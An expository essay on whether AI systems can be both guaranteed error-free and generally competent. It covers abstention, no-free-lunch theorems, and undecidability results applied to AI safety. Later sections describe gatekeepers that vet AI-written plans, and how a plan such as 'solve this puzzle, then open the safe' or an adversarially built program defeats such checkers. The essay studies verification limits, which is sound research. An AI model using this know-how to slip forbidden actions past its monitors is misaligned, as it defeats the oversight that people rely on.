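# Is guaranteed error-free behaviour incompatible with general competence?

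## What would count as error-free, guaranteed and generally competent

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. The full text appears in *The Essential Turing* (2004), whose editor, Jack Copeland, calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Whether Turing was right matters to anyone who wants an AI system that can take on almost any task and is guaranteed never to go wrong. To settle that, we first need to say what would count as infallible and what would count as intelligent.

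Turing made the remark in reply to an objection. He and the American logician Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine built for that job must therefore sometimes fail to give an answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would search for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any given formula. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He argued that its designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, and that mathematicians also make blunders when they try out new techniques. He said that several theorems come close to stating that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but that they leave open how much intelligence a machine may display if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

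In the case Turing described, a machine can remain infallible by not answering. Three years later, he gave a separate reason to expect mistakes, based on learning rather than logic. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), an article on Turing's ideas about machine intelligence, quotes his 1950 paper, where he wrote that learnt processes do not give complete certainty of result, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them.

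### Errors and specifications

A specification is a precise statement of what counts as correct behaviour, and an error is an output or action that violates it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, write this as a function F₀ that assigns to every possible input text s a set F₀(s) of acceptable outputs. A system h errs on s when its output h(s) lies outside F₀(s). ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a language model's plausible but false statements, which are one sort of error.)

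For some questions, the set of acceptable replies is easy to write down. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Two replies are acceptable, the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are unacceptable. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

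For most of what people ask of a general system, such as summarising a report or reorganising a company's files, there is no list of all the acceptable results, and two competent people may disagree about a borderline case. Suzuki and colleagues assume that F₀ exists, but they say that we will never know it completely and that it may change from one era to another. Even answers to short factual questions can be graded wrongly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a grader who looks for an exact match will mark a valid answer as a failure if the answer key omits it. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as a grader may occasionally accept an incorrect bluff. A measured error rate therefore always depends on the answer key or judge used.

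Turing described a version of this problem in 1947. He said a computing machine carries out its instructions without any "sense of proportion", so "trouble is bound to result" unless people tell it exactly what they mean. A program can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce something the user did not want. Whether that is an error depends on whether the specification is the instructions or what the user wanted. People can avoid this difficulty by specifying only what they can state exactly, such as that a summary must be under 200 words. They can check that property, and perhaps prove it, but it covers little of what makes a summary good. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) makes the same point about safety, where even stating the objective formally can be hard for a complex task.

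### Why zero errors is easy

Abstention means declining to answer or act, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for help. Coverage is the share or set of inputs on which a system gives a definite answer. A system is sound if every definite answer it gives is correct, however few it gives. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, states these ideas for yes-or-no questions about whether a number x belongs to a set A. The system may output Yes, No or Abstain. It errs if it outputs No when x is in A or Yes when x is not, and it is sound if it never errs. It covers a set of questions D if it outputs Yes or No on every question in D. Panigrahy and Sharan call soundness accuracy, and Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, call a sound system trustworthy.

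Abstaining does not count as an error under these definitions, so any system can avoid errors by never answering. Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions and rates its confidence in the answer it would give to each. It is very confident about 400 answers, all of which are right. It is fairly confident about another 400, of which 380 are right. It is guessing on the last 200, of which 100 are right. The operator chooses how confident the system must be before it answers.

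| The system answers | Definite answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | none given |
| only when very confident | 400 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| when fairly or very confident | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| always | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |

The first setting makes no errors and is worthless. Bastounis and colleagues similarly describe an AI that always answers "I don't know" as entirely reliable but not particularly useful. An error count alone is therefore a poor measure of a system, and it is more useful to know how many errors the system makes at a given coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this relationship between errors and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. Their paper, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studies programs that sort items into classes but may reject some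 items.

The best row depends on how serious an error is. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering has a positive expected score. With no penalty (t = 0), the system that always answers wins with 880 points. With t = 0.9, each error loses 9 points, so the system that always answers scores 880 − 1,080 = −200, while the one that skips only its guesses scores 780 − 180 = 600. With a 99-point penalty, the cautious 40% setting scores highest, at 400. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards the behaviour in the bottom row.

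Imamura treats abstention as an explicit output and distinguishes it from running forever, because a user waiting for an answer cannot tell a program that will never stop from a slow one. Some systems, however, have no safe way to abstain. If the software steering a car at speed declines to act, the car keeps moving, so the specification must define whether doing nothing is acceptable.

### Guarantees, bounds and general competence

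The system in the second row made no errors on 400 answers, but that doesn't establish how it will do on the next 400. A claim about future behaviour can be a guarantee or, more weakly, a bound. A guarantee is a proof, from stated assumptions, that no error occurs on any input in a stated range, such as a proof that a program correctly adds every pair of whole numbers below four billion. A bound is an argued upper limit, above zero, on how often errors occur, usually with a stated confidence. An example is "At most one answer in 10,000 is wrong, with 95% confidence, on questions like those in the test."

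Turing made a similar distinction in the 1947 lecture when discussing rounding errors in long calculations. People who calculate by hand can use common sense to judge how accurate their answers are. With an automatic computer, Turing said, the limits on error must come from proved inequalities. The alternative was to run the job several times, using an "electronic roulette wheel" to vary the rounding, and estimate the error statistically, but such estimates "leave much in doubt". A proved inequality can be a guarantee even though the answers are inexact, because a specification may allow a stated amount of error.

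General competence means high coverage with mostly correct answers over a wide and open-ended range of tasks. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a database and a calculator that answers a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never errs and it is useful, but its range is narrow. Range includes wording as well as subject. Bastounis and colleagues describe a hypothetical program, SpecialBot, that correctly solves every problem in a certain family when each is posed in one fixed phrasing, but may produce nothing if the same problem is phrased differently.

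Panigrahy and Sharan define competence much more strictly. They require a human-level system to have some chance of solving every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. A single such instance that the system can never solve disqualifies it. A system that fails this test could still be right on nearly everything people ask of it, so an impossibility result that uses this definition may not apply to a weaker one.

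### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that no general system can be free of error may mean any of the following.

(a) There is some input on which the system errs.

(b) Errors have a positive probability in use.

(c) Nobody can certify that the system never errs.

If (b) is true then (a) is true, since an error that has some chance of happening must happen on some input. But (a) can be true when (b) is false. For example, a shop till might add any two prices correctly except when both are exactly £7,000,000.01. The till errs on that input, but if nothing in the shop costs more than £500, the probability that it errs in use is zero.

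A system can err on infinitely many possible inputs and still have a negligible chance of erring on any given one. Suppose that half of all the texts people send to a system are longer than 100 characters, a quarter are longer than 200, an eighth are longer than 300, and so on. Suppose also that the system errs only on texts longer than 10,000 characters, and on all of those. It is then wrong on infinitely many possible inputs and right on only finitely many, but the chance of an error on a given input is 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. Suzuki and colleagues make this point against theorems showing that every language model must err on infinitely many inputs. They prove such a theorem themselves, and then prove that the probability of error can still be made as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data and advance knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

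An error rate "as close to zero as desired" is still not zero, so (b) can be literally true of a system whose errors are so rare that nobody will ever see one. The more worrying version of (b) is an irreducible error rate, one above zero that no improvement to the system could remove under the stated conditions. Arguments for (a) do not show that such a rate exists.

The probability in (b) also depends on who supplies the inputs. If the shop starts selling aircraft, the till may have to do the one sum it gets wrong. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. An attacker can cause such a shift deliberately. Bastounis and colleagues show that for any system that always answers questions in basic arithmetic, a person who has its code can write down questions on which it will fail, even if it rarely fails in ordinary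 use.

Claim (c) concerns what people can establish about a system, and it does not imply (a). For example, a tester might be given a sealed box that adds whole numbers of any length and never makes a mistake. The tester can type in sums and read the results but can't look inside. After any finite number of correct sums, the results fit equally well with a faulty box that goes wrong only on some sum nobody has tried. So the tester can never certify the box, even though it never errs. If the tester could read the program, a proof might be easy.

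Reading a program's code is not always enough to prove that the program is error-free. For example, a program might be built to check whether a text is a valid proof of a contradiction from the standard axioms of mathematics, and always answer "no". If the axioms are consistent, every answer is correct. But a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that, if the axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that they are, so nobody can use them to prove that the program is error-free either.

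Panigrahy and Sharan define accuracy and trust separately. They call a system trusted if its users assume it is accurate. They note that a system may be accurate without being trusted, because the available tools are too weak to show its accuracy, or trusted without being accurate. Turing's phrase "expected to be infallible" could refer to either accuracy or trust.

Any version of (c) also needs a scope. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), but people can prove that many particular programs stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues for a modern form of (c), that no algorithm can carry a safety check on a general AI system forward across changes the system makes to itself. The article accepts that the system can be checked at one fixed instant, and it calls whether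 a particular deployed system ever goes wrong in the way the theorem allows "an empirical question".

The mathematical evidence on the three claims consists of theorems about learning from examples, learning by acting, and what programs can decide. The practical evidence includes the public record of faults in software with proofs of correctness. Some general systems also pass their outputs through a checker that has been proved correct. For other general systems, there are measured error rates, statistical limits on how low a failure rate testing can establish, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

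## Theorems on learning without assumptions: no free lunch

Nobody can write rules in advance for everything people might ask of a general system, so it has to learn from examples and handle cases that the examples did not include. Logic alone cannot establish the right answers in those cases from the examples. The philosopher David Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience in 1748. In the 1990s, researchers turned it into the "no free lunch" theorems about learning programs. Some authors now cite these theorems to argue that AI systems are bound to make errors.

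### The average over all possible worlds

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the best-known of these theorems in the mid-1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, introduce it with an example in which someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, before tasting it, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The only evidence is how the oatmeal tasted on earlier mornings.

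There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction method gives a guess for each of the seven records the eater might have at the start of a morning (none yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT or NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. The table shows two of them. Both guess T on the first day. After that, "Repeat" guesses that today will be like yesterday, and "Switch" guesses the opposite.

| What happens | Repeat guesses | Errors | Switch guesses | Errors |
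|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | TTT | 0 | TNN | 2 |
| TTN | TTT | 1 | TNN | 1 |
| TNT | TTN | 2 | TNT | 0 |
| TNN | TTN | 1 | TNT | 1 |
| NTT | TNT | 2 | TTN | 2 |
| NTN | TNT | 3 | TTN | 1 |
| NNT | TNN | 2 | TTT | 2 |
| NNN | TNN | 1 | TTT | 3 |

Both methods have an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The average is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8 = 1/2. The other 126 methods have the same scores, because on any morning exactly one of the two outcomes makes the guess wrong. For a given method, each pattern of right and wrong guesses therefore belongs to exactly one history. One pattern has no errors, three have one, three have two and one has three, so the choice of method only determines which histories have few errors.

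Wolpert and Schaffer proved this for classification, where a program studies labelled examples and then labels new ones. Suppose that every bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are then eight kinds of bowl, and the program knows the right label for six. With two possible labels, there are four ways to label the other two kinds. Whichever way the program picks, it gets both kinds right in one of the four possible cases, one kind right in two cases, and neither right in one. In general, if we count only errors on cases outside the training data and give every possible labelling equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2 with two labels. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a version in which the rate is (k − 1)/k for k labels, or 90% for ten.

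Wolpert summarized the result as "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation, for example, is a standard procedure that tests several algorithms on held-out data and keeps the one that does best. Averaged over all worlds, it does no better than a procedure that keeps the worst.

### A failure for every learner

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook on machine learning has a version that does not depend on how likely each world is. If a learner sees labels for no more than half of the possible cases, there is some task on which its expected error rate, counted over all cases, is at least 1/4, while another learner makes no errors on that task. The 1/4 arises because at least half of the cases are unseen and, averaged over all labellings, the learner gets half of those wrong. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average. The other learner can simply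 ignore the data and always output the correct labelling for that task.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam considered machines that predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. A universal learning machine would have to eventually learn every pattern that a computer can generate, and it would have to be a computer program itself. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no machine meets both conditions. For any predicting program, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the program predicts from the earlier bits. The program is wrong about every bit, but a computer can generate the sequence by running the program and reversing each prediction.

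For example, a program might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It starts by guessing 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 again, and the third bit is 1. The sequence simply alternates, 101010…, yet the program gets every bit wrong. It is easy to write another program that learns this sequence and everything the first one learns. But the improved program can be defeated in the same way, so, in Putnam's words, "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

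Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, asks how common such failures are. A method succeeds on an infinite sequence if it eventually stops making errors. Every method succeeds on only countably many sequences (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many. Once the errors stop, the method's guesses match the rest of the sequence, so the method and a finite opening stretch together determine each sequence it succeeds on, and we can number all the finite stretches.

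Belot also considers a weaker standard, under which the share of wrong guesses only has to shrink towards zero. A method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences too, but these are still rare in the following sense. If two players take turns adding bits to a sequence, the second can ensure that the method fails on the finished sequence, whatever the first does.

Putnam's argument leaves open the more modest aim of learning all fairly simple patterns. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. For any predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate a sequence that defeats it, by running the predictor and outputting the opposite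 of each prediction. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be much less than n.

No short program can learn all sequences up to a high complexity, though a short program can still learn some very complex ones. For example, a program that always guesses 0 eventually succeeds on a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

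Legg's result also bears on claim (c), that nobody can certify a system. In any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number m such that nobody can prove, for any n above m, that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is a contradiction because a predictor this powerful has no short description. Legg puts m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, which is low, since 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of text. But the unprovable statement is extremely demanding, and a proof about a narrower class of patterns may still be possible.

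### From the theorems to unavoidable error

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) treats language models' false statements as a problem of generalising from examples. It cites the no free lunch theorem for the claim that, without an assumption about the test cases, no result of learning can be judged better than another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an algorithm that does well on some tasks must do badly on the rest, and that any claim of general learning therefore assumes a particular distribution of tasks.

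One could argue that error is unavoidable as follows. A generally competent system must give definite answers about cases it has not seen, but its training data are logically compatible with any answer to those cases. Every learner therefore does badly in some possible worlds, and on average across all possible worlds it does no better than guessing. A general system has to cope with whatever world it finds itself in, so no improvement can eliminate its errors.

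The argument's weak point is the move from all possible worlds to the one in which people will use the system. In the oatmeal example, giving the eight histories equal weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each morning's taste. Any method of predicting a fair coin is right half the time on average, so every method scores 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early critique from 1995 by Rao and colleagues, which describes the equal weighting as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Lattimore and Hutter point out that if the sky had been blue for the last 1,000 years, someone who weighted all possibilities equally would still think green as likely as blue tomorrow. Some unequal weightings also make all algorithms equivalent, but only those weightings with a similar symmetry.

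Wolpert replied that anyone who says the real distribution over worlds is not uniform must show that it favours their own algorithm, since as many weightings of worlds favour algorithm A over B as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this counts all weightings equally, which applies the original uniformity assumption to weightings instead of worlds, and that Wolpert never justified it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a physical chance process selecting worlds. Wolpert accepted that some algorithms do better in practice because the real distribution is not uniform. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a 50% error rate, or any other particular rate, from an actual program.

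Putnam's result needs no weighting, but it concerns a sequence built to defeat one particular predictor. A general way to produce such a sequence is to work out the predictor's guess at each step and do the opposite. An attacker with a copy of the program could do that, much as Bastounis and colleagues showed for systems that answer arithmetic questions, but the weather does not change in response to a forecaster's guesses.

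Legg also found that patterns that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. A single short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate for all large enough n. By the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is hard to see how a physical process could produce a sequence that this program could not learn. But the program is far too slow to use, and it may make many errors before it settles on the right pattern.

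### Assumptions that make learning possible

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms were never meant to work without assumptions. The user supplies data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules. Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule that made the fewest errors on the training examples. If the training examples and later cases are independent draws from the same source, and the set of rules is not too large for the amount of data, the chosen rule's expected error rate is close to that of the best rule in the set. An algorithm that instead picks the rule with the most training errors ends up close to the worst, so, given a model, empirical risk minimisation is provably better.

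This justification does not extend to the model. If the best rule in the set is wrong 30% of the time, the algorithm will be wrong about that often too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, which will rest on earlier experience and further assumptions and so lead back to Hume's problem. They add that the method and the model are much harder to separate in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, so there may be no clearly stated assumption to check. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) similarly argues that a general-purpose system's built-in preferences may happen to suit a given task, but only experiments can establish whether they do.

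Lattimore and Hutter propose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, as the one assumption for all subjects. They give more weight to worlds that a short program can describe. Under that weighting, they prove that some algorithm has an expected error rate below 1/2, though they call this result "extremely weak". They also describe an algorithm that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its training data, and they show how it can go wrong. Suppose the correct label of each of the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111 is its first bit. If the algorithm trains on the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0, so it guesses that all labels are 0 and gets the remaining eight wrong. If coin flips determine which strings it trains on, the algorithm will probably get every remaining string right.

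Lattimore and Hutter concede that their algorithm needs well-chosen training data and is computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually reach the right one, but may never be able to tell that it has. In practice, people would have to use a computable approximation. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument applies to any such approximation of universal prediction, so each one will fail to learn some computable pattern. Simplicity also depends on the language we use to write descriptions, and any predictor favours what is simple in some language.

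Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data and neural networks both favour simplicity. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including tables and photographs. For most of the tables and for the photographs, the compressed labels and the network together took up less space than the plain list of labels. Labels drawn uniformly at random almost never compress much, so the researchers could reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the real labels were drawn that way.

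They then rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images with no spatial structure and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. They could still prove limits on the networks' error rates that accounted for most of the measured performance. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences with shorter formulas, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

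These findings are evidence against treating all worlds as equally likely, but they don't show that a learner can avoid all errors. Goldblum and colleagues accept that there are problems no learner can solve, and they set aside inputs that an attacker has designed or that differ from the training data. If data can be compressed, that shows only that a learner can do better than chance. For example, labels that follow a simple rule 95% of the time and are random the rest of the time compress well, but no learner could reliably predict them all correctly.

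In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) also challenge Goldblum and colleagues' argument by asking what its complexity is measured relative to and why that measure should be the right one. If the answer is that the measure has worked on past datasets, no free lunch applies again, with each past learning problem as a single data point. Every possible next problem is logically consistent with the problems a learner has already met, however many there are.

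Their own guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it does not rule out error. They describe an ideal predictor that weighs up all programs and has all its designers' background information. Its total loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fitted what happened, exceeds any rival's by at most a small constant plus the amount of extra information about the data built into the rival. The ideal predictor is not computable, and they say we cannot be sure it will predict accurately. It may do badly, but only if no realistic alternative would have done much better.

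### What a guarantee has to assume

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much depends on the assumption. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must work out the rest. There are 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) that fit these observations, with no further clue as to which is right. For any unseen input, these rules are evenly divided among all 19 possible outputs.

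Now suppose that the rule is a straight line, ax + b, computed modulo 19, so that 18 is followed by 0. Two observations are enough to determine a and b, and here they give the rule "output the input". If the straight-line assumption is true, the learner is guaranteed to get all sixteen unseen inputs right. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), also modulo 19, fits the observations equally well. If that is the true rule, a learner that assumes a straight line fits its training data perfectly and gets all sixteen unseen inputs wrong.

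Without any assumption about the rule, every definite answer about an unseen input is wrong in some possible world. Only a learner that abstains on all sixteen is certain to make no errors. So nobody can prove from training data alone that a learner is sound on unseen cases, which is a version of claim (c). Claims (a) and (b) do not follow for the actual world, because a learner whose assumption is true may never make an error.

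## Theorems on what programs can decide about programs

The learners in the no-free-lunch theorems go wrong because their data don't determine the answer. Other theorems limit what any program can work out about other programs, even when it has their full code and an exact specification. Turing had theorems of this kind in mind when he made his 1947 remark about infallible machines. These limits apply to AI systems because they are programs too.

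### Halting, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input.

Suppose that a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when run on its own code. D runs forever if H predicts that p will stop, and stops if H predicts that p will run forever. When D runs on its own code, it therefore runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

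In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every property that depends only on a program's behaviour is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Take the property of outputting 7 when given the input 1. To find out whether some program p halts, we could write a new program that runs p and then outputs 7. The new program has the property exactly when p halts, so anyone who could always detect the property could solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

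A similar argument gives a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose that a set of axioms proves only true statements, that a computer can check its proofs, and that for every program that runs forever there is a proof that it does. We could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never will. Since the halting problem can't be solved, there must be programs that run forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. Stronger axioms may settle some of these cases, but they leave others open.

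### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies the halting problem to AI safety. They assume a best case in which people have a perfectly reliable set of strategies for keeping humans from harm, written in a precise programming language. They argue that even then nobody could guarantee that a superintelligent machine would stay contained, because no program can always decide whether running another program will harm humans. Their proof considers a program that runs a calculation and does harm only if the calculation ends. Anyone who could always tell whether such a program is harmful could solve the halting problem.

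Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, develops this in more detail. An AI assistant writes small programs, called plans, and a gatekeeper reads each plan and decides whether it may run. One rule is that a plan must never open a certain safe. The assistant submits the plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which obeys the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

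For example, a plan might go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. So although the plan is only a few lines long and easy to read, nobody knows whether it would ever open the safe.

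A gatekeeper that sees a plan open the safe has conclusive evidence against it. If nothing has happened after 1,000 steps, the plan may still open the safe at step 1,001. Many safe plans can be shown to be safe by other evidence, such as a proof. But Pérez-Acle shows that no system of checkable evidence can cover all the safe plans without also covering some unsafe ones. If one did, it would confirm, for every calculation that never ends, that it never ends, which is impossible.

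Two other rules are even harder to check. One, for confidentiality, requires a plan to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. The other requires a plan to eventually answer every request.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
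| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, it may be incomplete rather than different. A request without an answer today may get one tomorrow, and nobody can watch a plan answer infinitely many requests. Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules that a plan can satisfy by taking a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can then establish compliance.

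However, a gatekeeper does not have to approve every safe plan. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations exactly when some checkable set contains every plan it must admit and no plan it must refuse. The set may or may not include the other safe plans. For example, the eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system lets small extension programs into the system's core only if it can prove them safe, and it rejects some safe programs as a result. If a gatekeeper must admit every safe plan, no checkable set meets Pérez-Acle's condition, so the gatekeeper cannot meet all its obligations.

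The number of safe plans a gatekeeper loses in this way depends on its method. Pérez-Acle tried a very crude method on simplified machines with only a few possible states. It admitted a machine only if the machine had no way at all of performing the forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. On a complete collection of 483,641 very short programs, better methods certified 98.2% for safety and abstained on the rest, without error. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

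### Time limits and finite machines

Every real computer has a finite memory, and most programs run under a time limit. Either fact makes the halting problem decidable. If a plan may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for T steps and see what it does. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a program that runs for more than 2ᵐ steps must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever.

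Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment is decidable for AI systems restricted to finite machines that always halt. They are right, but exhaustive checking is infeasible for all but the smallest machines. Just 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, have about 10⁹⁰ possible states.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker, even one that analyses a plan's code instead of running it, can be right about every plan and always finish well before the time limit. Consider a plan that runs the checker on the plan's own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". If the verdict comes early enough for the plan to act on it within the time limit, it is wrong. So a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on this plan. By a similar argument, it also needs about as much memory as the plans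 it judges.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against plans written to defeat it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran each plan for the full time limit and was always right. The other seven were wrong every time. They included one that ran each plan for half the time limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

An operator can still guarantee that the safe stays shut by running the plan inside a monitor that blocks the forbidden operation whenever the plan attempts it. The operator then doesn't need to predict what the plan will do, but the monitor must be able to recognise the forbidden operation as it happens. Opening a safe is easy to recognise, but an action may be harmful only because of its much later effects. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in these theorems is a specified event, not a model of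 harm.

### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

A system that must answer yes or no to every instance of an undecidable question will sometimes be wrong. This proves claim (a), that the system errs on some input, for any general system that is not allowed to abstain. Turing pointed out that a system can avoid these errors if it may abstain, so the question is how often it must do so.

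Panigrahy and Sharan, whose paper appeared at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing in 2026, prove that such a system has to give up at least one answer that people can work out. Suppose that a system A reads a program's code and outputs "well-behaved" if the program stops on every input, "not well-behaved" if it doesn't, or "don't know". In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. The proof uses a program G, which contains a copy of A and can refer to its own code:

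1. Run A on the code of G.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever at line 2, so A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore output something else, in which case G goes on to line 3 and stops. That makes G well-behaved, so "not well-behaved" would also be wrong. An accurate A can therefore only output "don't know".

That argument also proves that G stops, if A is accurate. People who trust A assume that it is, so they can conclude that G is well-behaved. A cannot output this conclusion without making it false. The theorem requires trust as well as accuracy because, if A were accurate but nobody assumed so, nobody could use the argument to solve the problem that A cannot.

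People have less of an advantage here than it may seem. The proof does not stop A from stating that *if* A is accurate, then G is well-behaved, and without trust the argument establishes only that. To conclude that G is well-behaved, people must add the premise that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this premise to rest on anything, including a good record in tests. If it rests on such a record, the conclusion about G is no more certain than the record. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could reach the same conclusion, but it would have a similar blind spot for a program built from its own code, as would any improved version of A.

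John Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that people have mathematical insights that no machine can have. Critics have replied that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every AI system.

Their full proof does not require A to always finish or to give consistent answers. The program now takes two inputs, a program P and a record T of everything A did when it analysed P:

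1. If T is not a valid record of A analysing P, stop.
2. If T ends with the output "well-behaved", run P on the input (P, T), and output "Not" followed by whatever P outputs.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

If A is accurate, this program always stops. It can check a finite record in finite time, and it runs P only if A has found P to be well-behaved, in which case P stops. If A could analyse this program and output "well-behaved", leaving a record R, we could give the program its own code and R as input. At line 2, it would run itself on that same input and put "Not" in front of the result. Its output would have to equal that same output with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible. An accurate system therefore has no chance of giving the right answer, even if it answers partly at random.

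The same method works for other properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and does not itself enter harmful states. It also works with time limits. For any A that runs for slightly less than T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps if A is accurate. This has a short proof, but A must output "don't know" about that program.

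Absolute accuracy is a demanding requirement, so they also consider calibration. If a calibrated system outputs "halts" with probability p, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that runs the system on the program's own code many times to estimate whether the system outputs "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts.

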